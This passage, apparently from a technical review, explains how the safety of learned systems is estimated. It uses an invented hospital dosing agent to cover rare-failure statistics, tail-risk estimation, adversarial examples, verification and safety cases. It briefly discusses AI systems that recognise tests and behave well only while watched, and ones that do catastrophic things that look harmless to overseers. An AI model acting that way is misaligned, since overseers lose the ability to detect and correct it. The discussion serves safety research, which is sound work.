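All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. Suppose each of a doctor's decisions carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal error. Over a million decisions, the doctor's chance of making no fatal error is less than 1 in 20,000. The regret for the product can't exceed that figure, however unsafe the agent is, so a low regret would not be evidence that the agent is safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm also keeps the sum of the extra risks close to zero, which is still informative over a long run. They add that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

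The distance check needs a good measure of similarity, and the 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect novelty detector. In its example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a useful measure would have to treat the two as very different. Developers could compute distances using a network's hidden layers, but a dialysis patient might then look familiar for the reason given above.

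The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that the agent knows and can learn. As with behaviour cloning, no fixed rule based on the records describes real doctors exactly, and a class large enough to come close may take too many questions to learn. The algorithm's list of candidate policies would also be enormous, and Plaut and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use.

### When people take over

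In the theory, the mentor answers immediately and as well as if they had been in charge all along, but real people often have to take over suddenly, with little time to understand the situation.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and it hit the water a little over four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone. Both systems relied on a person as the last safeguard, though two accidents don't establish how often that safeguard fails.

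The number of handovers matters too. A ward with 20 patients needs 480 dosing decisions a day. If the agent hands over 5% of them, doctors get one question an hour. If it hands over 20%, they get four an hour and may start approving whatever the agent suggests. At 0.1%, they get one question every two days and may get out of practice, even though the cases that reach them are likely to be unusually hard.

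The developers therefore have to measure the doctors' error rate on the cases the agent actually hands over, under normal working conditions. The doctors' average error rate isn't a good substitute because it includes the easy cases that the agent now keeps. The developers also need to decide what the agent does while it waits for an answer, since withholding a dose can be dangerous too.

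## Failures too rare to appear in tests

Passing doubtful cases to a doctor doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong. If one such mistake could kill a patient, the invented hospital might want fewer than one in a million decisions to go wrong this way. A network that failed once in a million decisions would have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 held-out cases without a failure, so the test would rarely distinguish it from a network that never fails.

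### The zero-failure rule

If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand clean cases therefore give a limit of about 0.03%. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean decisions, which would take the 20-patient ward 17 years at 480 decisions a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions, and if the developers retrain the network in response, the count restarts from zero.

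In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion hours of flight. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running day and night would need 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

### The arguments of 1993 and a reply

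NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded from this arithmetic in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But engineers can confirm that independence only by observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system.

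Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n decisions without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about a half. A hospital that has seen 3 million decisions without a failure would then have about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 3 million.

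Someone who has other grounds for trusting the system can start from a more favourable belief. Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million". The method then assumes the worst distribution of rates that fits this statement. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the worst case is a 90% chance that it is exactly one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in a million. Clean decisions make the second possibility less likely, and after n of them the odds in favour of the first are

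9 × e^(n × 0.0000009)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830,000 decisions without a failure, instead of 3 million. For the aviation target, the same kind of prior belief reduces the testing needed from 342,000 years to about 95,000, so almost all the confidence would still have to come from prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest this evidence could come from how developers built, trained and verified the network. But nothing in generalisation theory supports a figure like one in 10 million, and the method also assumes that cases are independent and the environment doesn't change.

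### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test with no failures is more informative if some cases came closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces 999 refusals may produce harmful instructions on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt does so on any one attempt its elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger deployment.

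Each prompt gets the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many draws, predicts that under fairly general conditions the share of prompts above a given score eventually falls off exponentially. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. With invented numbers:

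| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 prompts, and the other two come from the line. In this example, −ln p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so a model that looks safe in a test can still receive a prompt in deployment that often causes the failure.

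Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, because typical prompts contain little information about extreme ones.

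These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the prompts came from the same source in both. The method also assumes that unseen failures are more extreme versions of the near misses in the test. If the dosing network fails only for dialysis patients and the test includes none, the ten highest scores will not reveal this failure. The hospital would also need a different score, because a network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input. The distance between the predicted risk and the cutoff might work, but not for mistakes the network makes with high confidence.

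Measuring a small elicitation probability can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by sampling from a copy of the model steered towards harmful answers, then correcting the estimate for the steering.

### Making failures common in a simulator

Researchers call this importance sampling, and it works for simulators too. Developers change the simulator so that dangerous situations come up often, then correct for the change with importance weights, as they would for a distribution shift. A run's weight is its probability in the original simulator divided by its probability in the altered one.

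Suppose the dosing agent fails only when three sensor faults occur in the same hour. Each fault has a probability of 1 in 200 per hour, so all three occur together in one hour out of 8 million. The developers raise each probability to a half, so one run in eight has all three faults, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.005/0.5)³, or one in a million. If 400 of 10,000 altered runs fail, the estimated failure probability is 4 in 100 million, give or take about 5%. The original simulator would need 10 billion runs to produce 400 failures.

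The estimate depends on the simulator's probabilities. If a loose cable causes all three faults at once in one hour out of 10,000, the real failure probability is about 800 times higher than the estimate. The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated and real data "sim-to-real shift", and it is a particular problem for rare events, because there are few real ones to check the simulator against.

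The developers must also know which situations to make common. When they don't, a program can search for them. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three language models with one to four layers. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often it produced each output token, then chose tokens with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. The importance sampling methods, which used gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely, gave better estimates than plain sampling and methods based on the models' internal values.

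Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because some of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. Without the adjustment, the search often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and estimates zero, which is the most dangerous mistake such a method can make.

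### Estimating from inside the network

There are failures that no feasible search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

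The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to estimate the failure probabilities of neural networks in a similar way. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a hypothetical system that behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. ARC is especially interested in AI systems that might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, because a search for bad behaviour could miss such systems.

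The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one unusual input activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%. Wu and Hilton used a milder assumption. They split each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

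Parulekar and Liu's alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass at each of nine levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The altered copies must be realistic, so the method relies on a fitted model of which internal states occur.

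Splitting was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A hospital would probably prefer overestimates, but recombination's tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that the true value is below its estimate.

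Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method tracks the averages, how the units vary together, and the main ways their values depart from a bell curve.

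The method was tested on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually produce no such event. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities almost a hundred times smaller.

However, nobody would deploy a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated dependencies between units important, and the current method ignores them. ARC hopes to keep track of these dependencies by updating the estimate after every training step, but it is a long way from doing so, and the dosing network's developers can't use any of this work yet. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small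 trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invites others to work on random networks first.

### Adversarial examples

Other methods search for the worst input, regardless of its probability. They became important after researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer.

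Suppose a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a sigmoid. The sum for one picture is −1, so the output is 27%. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and the output becomes 73%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.02. A test with random noise would therefore find no harmful change, even though one exists. Deep networks aren't linear, but they are often close enough to linear over small distances for the attack to work.

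According to the National Academies, stickers and similar alterations to real objects can also fool vision systems. In a hospital without attackers, the agent can fool its own network by searching for doses that the network rates highly.

Adversarial training includes the attack in the training loop. For each training case, a program looks for the permitted change d that raises the loss most, and the update then reduces the loss on the changed case. Training thus tries to minimise

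average over cases of [the largest loss(x + d, y) over all changes d no bigger than ε]

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the network still gets right under attack. According to the National Academies' 2025 report, researchers have made progress but have not got much beyond 70% on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark. Measured robust accuracy can also be too high, because a stronger attack may find errors that the tested attacks missed. Wu and Hilton note that training against one way of searching for bad inputs generally gives weak protection against others.

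### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a model called "learning with catastrophes", which covers more kinds of failure than those caused by small changes to pictures. A catastrophe is anything so bad that it must not happen even once. The agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of everything it observed and did. It should earn about as much reward as the best policy that never causes a catastrophe.

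During training, the developers can show any transcript to an oracle, which judges whether it is catastrophic. The transcript can be made up, so the agent can learn about fatal doses without giving one. Unlike the mentor in the work on asking for help, the oracle is unavailable once the agent is acting in the world.

With unlimited computing power, developers could prevent catastrophic failures with a simple procedure. Before each episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript was catastrophic, they would add it to the training data with a penalty and start again. For a competent learner, this process ends, because the number of penalised transcripts is limited by how long the learner takes to find a policy free of catastrophes. But developers can't run every case in practice, since the hospital's network has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs for a single decision and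 far more for a whole episode.

The practical substitute is a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment and earns a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The agent trains on every transcript in which the adversary succeeds, and begins a real episode only after the adversary has failed N games in a row. This method is reliable only if the adversary finds failures at least as well as real use exposes them. If each new type of failure took twice as long to find as the one before, starting at two seconds, the adversary would take 34 years to find the thirtieth, while thousands of hospitals using the agent might run into it much sooner.

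Christiano suggests that a person could serve as the oracle for weak systems, but that a more capable system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. For such a system, he would want the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. ARC also says it doesn't currently know how to build a detector that would catch enough catastrophes while still letting a useful system pass.

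Another objection is to Christiano's assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This would be false if the oracle judged only outcomes, because an environment could always make a patient's blood pressure collapse, whatever the dose. The oracle must therefore condemn a transcript only when the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were ones it should have been able to handle. This makes the problem solvable in principle, but someone has to decide which observations are plausible and which decisions were terrible given what the agent knew. For a new drug or a new disease, doctors might disagree about both.

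### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a stated set makes the network break a rule. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the layers. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "dangerous" if z is positive. We want to prove that it does so whenever x₁ is between 4 and 6 and x₂ is between 1 and 3.

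The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 5 and 9, and so is h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 4 − 3 and largest at 6 − 1, so h₂ is between 1 and 5. These ranges give z a lower bound of 5 − 5 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is negative, so the proof fails.

The property is true all the same. Both hidden units are active for all these inputs, so z equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 1.5. The calculation combined the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although no input produces both. Splitting the range of x₁ at 5 solves the problem:

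| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | Smallest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 | −0.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows together cover every case, which proves the property. But halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million boxes, and halving them again produces about a trillion. Modern verifiers use tighter limits than plain intervals and split only where it helps. They can also split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, but k undecided units can still require 2ᵏ cases.

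Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a very large table of advice for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017, Katz and others introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to prove properties of these networks, for instance that they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a stated range of distances and speeds. The networks later became a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs.

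Such rules are easy to write down because every input has a physical meaning. Nobody can write a comparable rule requiring a network to report any pedestrian in a picture, because nobody can define which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. The National Academies make the same point about cars. A second network could supply the definition, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

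Researchers therefore often verify local robustness instead. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. The proof covers pictures very close to the labelled one, but not a pedestrian in a different pose or in the rain. If the network gets the original picture wrong, the proof can show only that it gives the same wrong answer after every such change.

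The dosing network's inputs are measurements and a dose, so the developers could write some useful rules, such as "if systolic pressure is below 80, never rate a dose above 20 mg as safe". A proof that the network obeys this rule would hold even for doses that the agent found by searching, and in all 48 decisions of a stay. The proof wouldn't help if a faulty cuff reported a pressure of 110 when the true pressure was 75.

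## Assembling the evidence for a system in use

A proof about the dosing network covers every pressure reading, but the hospital needs separate evidence that the readings are right. Developers bring the proof and the other evidence together in a safety case. They set out what the system must not do, break this down into smaller claims, and give the evidence for each. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good model. It requires evidence for each safety claim and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

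### From a hazard to a failure budget

Safety engineers begin by listing the hazards and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. In the invented hospital, the main hazard is a dangerous fall in blood pressure after a dose that the network wrongly rated safe. Suppose the hospital accepts this in at most 1 stay in 500. That is the failure budget. A stay has 48 decisions, so by the union bound it is enough to keep the risk per decision below

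0.2% / 48 ≈ 0.0042%, or 1 in 24,000

The held-out test only showed that the network's error rate is below 0.29%, a bound about 70 times too high. The developers could collect more data and train a better network, or catch its errors elsewhere in the system. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between these options. A 70-fold reduction in errors through training alone would be very hard, so the developers add a check.

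### What a backup check is worth

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write a set of rules, and a separate program applies them to every dose the network has approved. The developers try the program on 300 doses known to be dangerous and it stops all of them, so the exact upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. A dangerous dose now reaches the patient only if both safeguards fail:

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(check fails, given that the network failed)

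If the failures are independent, the second factor is 1%. The risk is then 0.0029% per decision and at most 0.14% per stay, which is within the budget.

But the network and the check use readings from the same blood pressure cuff. If the cuff reads too high, both may approve a dose they should reject. The table shows what happens if some share of the network's errors has a cause that always makes the check fail too, while the check misses 1% of the rest.

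| Share of the network's errors with a shared cause | Both fail, per decision | Stays affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0029% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.0058% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 0.032% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| No check at all | 0.29% | 14% |

The check still helps in every row, but a shared cause behind just 1% of the network's errors doubles the risk and exceeds the budget. The trial with 300 dangerous doses would probably not reveal the problem, because the network gets most dangerous doses right. The check matters for the few that the network gets wrong, and the developers have 20 of those from the held-out test. Even if the check stops all 20, its miss rate on such doses could be as high as 14%, which would allow a failure in 1.9% of stays.

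Engineers therefore try to design the check so that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the network. It could use a second sensor and rules written by people who didn't build the network. A second network trained on the same records would be a poor check because it would probably make many of the same errors.

### The dosing agent's safety case

Here is a short version of the case. All the evidence in it is invented.

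| Premise | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network rates a dangerous dose safe in at most 0.29% of decisions | 20 errors in 10,000 held-out cases | Measured, for doses that doctors chose |
| The held-out cases are independent | The 20 errors come from 20 patients | Assumed, partly checked |
| The 0.29% also holds for doses that the agent picks | None yet | Assumed |
| New patients resemble past ones | Labelled samples after launch | Assumed at launch |
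| The check misses at most 1% of dangerous doses | No misses in 300 trials | Measured |
| The check does as well on doses that the network gets wrong | 20 out of 20 stopped, which is too few to show it | Assumed |
| The risk per stay is at most 48 times the average risk per decision | Union bound | Proved |
| If the pressure reading is below 80, the network never rates a dose above 20 mg safe | Formal verification | Proved |
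| The pressure readings are right | Monthly tests of the cuffs | Assumed between tests |
| A doctor responds within ten minutes when the check stops a dose | Response times on the ward | Measured |

If every premise is true, a failure happens in at most 0.14% of stays. Each of the two measured error limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The formal proof isn't used to calculate the 0.14%, but it rules out one of the worst mistakes as long as the reading is right.

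The weak premises are those about the agent's own choices and the check's performance on the network's errors. The developers could replace both with a measurement by testing the whole agent while a doctor watches every dose. They would count a stay as a failure if a dose passed both safeguards and then caused a fall, or if the doctor had to stop it. By the zero-failure rule, about 1,500 stays without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets its budget. A ward with 20 patients would need 150 days to show this, or about 240 days if one stay fails.

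Counting whole stays avoids the problem that hours within a stay are dependent. The trial is feasible only because the budget is modest, and its conclusions still depend on later patients resembling those who took part.

### After the launch

When the check stops a dose, the agent withholds it and calls a doctor. A rise in these interruptions also gives the hospital an early warning. With 14,400 decisions a month and an error rate of 0.2%, the check should stop about 29 dangerous doses a month. If doctors confirmed 50 in one month, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, and the hospital could switch the agent off before anyone came to harm. A batch of faulty cuffs would not cause this rise, because the check would miss those errors too. The hospital therefore also needs labelled random samples, with readings from a separate device.

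The National Academies want developers to run an "outer loop", in which they look for new kinds of case, collect data on them and retrain. This conflicts with the rest of the safety case, because every retrained network needs new tests. One compromise is to retrain rarely and first run the new network silently alongside the old one, so that developers can compare its ratings of the same doses with the outcomes. But the agent might choose different doses once it uses the new network, so the supervised trial also has to start again.

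The hospital should write the rules for switching off and retraining the network before launch, while nobody has a reason to explain away a month of poor results.

### What official guidance asks for

The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system and set its own requirements for test data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right.

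European aviation has a more detailed scheme. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe joint work by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight control software. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and verification coming up the right. The EASA project turned the V into a W by adding a cycle for data and training in the middle:

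1. Derive requirements for the data, and collect separate sets for training, validation and testing.
2. Choose the candidate architectures and the measures of success, then train and select one model.
3. Evaluate that model on the test set, and pass its performance guarantee and known failures to the safety assessment.
4. Transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
5. Have the data and their use checked independently.

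Generalisation bounds come in at the third step. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse. The fourth step addresses a problem outside the theory. Developers often simplify a network to fit the onboard hardware, and the guarantee may no longer apply to the network that flies. The engineers also want a monitor that checks whether incoming data fit the intended distribution. The work dates from 2020 and 2021, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation of certification.

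The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence that a model meets its safety requirements in every defined operating scenario. Developers can get this evidence by testing the model on data kept separate from the training data or by analysing the model itself. The guidance is part of AMLAS, York's method for building a safety argument in stages, from the system's hazards to the deployed model. For cars, the international specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) also calls for a safety argument covering the AI components.

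Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to faults, for instance with backups. If a system keeps learning in use, they will also have to limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. The article doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so developers still have to set and defend their own.

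### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis offer the best field evidence for a system that relies heavily on learned components. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It compares the taxis with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployment and with suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent, although for rare types this could reflect a lack of data.

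Serious crashes are so rare that the size of the reduction remains quite uncertain. In a later update, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 35 fewer than expected. That works out to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 38. If crashes happen independently, the exact 95% interval for the reduction is 77% to 98%, before allowing for any error in the estimate for human drivers.

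It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better, or about 470 million with one. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's total as 271 million miles in September 2026. Federal records for the year to May 2026 contain one death. In that crash, the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle.

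Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions about crashes in general. Waymo must report even tiny bumps, while people often don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On this basis, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The judgements were subjective, but the true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about two thirds of the relevant crashes.

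Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers without a driver. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers injury rates regardless of how well they drive. Waymo later expanded to freeways but paused that service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. A safety case should include rules for restricting a system in this way.

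The results don't apply to other driverless cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they tested for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Most other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but this comparison doesn't show how often the cars crash.

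Even for Waymo, the evidence covers the whole system, including its sensors and the layer that checks every path, and doesn't include an error rate for any single network. Waymo also updated its software many times over those miles, so the record is better evidence of how well the company develops and checks its cars than of how one fixed set of weights performs.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

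Medicine has a well-known example of what can happen without local testing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and others published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored a stay with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alarm threshold tested, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all stays.

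In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The original version used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. An order is a good predictor of sepsis, but it also means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the warning comes too late to help much. Researchers at Michigan later found that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act. The dosing agent's developers should therefore test their network on patients whom no doctor is worried about yet.

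The test covered one version of the model at one hospital system, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy elsewhere. But each hospital could have run the same test on its own records before turning on the alarms.

### Agents built on language models

There is no comparable field record for agents built on language models, so the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve further metrics in four groups:

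- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same
- Robustness: how much success drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions
- Predictability: calibration, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score, which combines the two
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are

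They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and again with reworded instructions, altered formats and simulated faults.

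Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. But agents still often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. On GAIA, their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures than before, and for some of the newest models it was worse. The agents handled technical faults well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording.

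The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1. One that has a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, given enough runs. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is much easier to use safely, because the developers can find out which tasks to withhold from it.

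This metric isn't as independent of accuracy as Rabanser and colleagues intend. If an agent's chance of success on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its score for that task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the agent has improved. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from how they measure consistency. Also, with only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

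They acknowledge other limits, such as using one set-up per benchmark and letting a language model judge the rule violations. They also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, which would be true of a model that never fails, but current models are far from that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, likewise advises organisations not to assume that a capable model makes a reliable agent.

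Others have changed the scheme for practical use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for agents that act on the world, recoverability and governability. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects a combined score and requires a minimum for each metric, set before the runs begin. This is closer to a failure budget, because good calibration can't make up for occasional unauthorised payments.

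The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and companies have released stronger ones since. Anyone who wants to use one can repeat the runs on their own tasks, but 26 tasks would be too few to show that an agent meets a strict budget for rule violations. Even if the agent ran 26 independent tasks once each and broke no rules, the exact upper limit on its violation rate would be about 11%.
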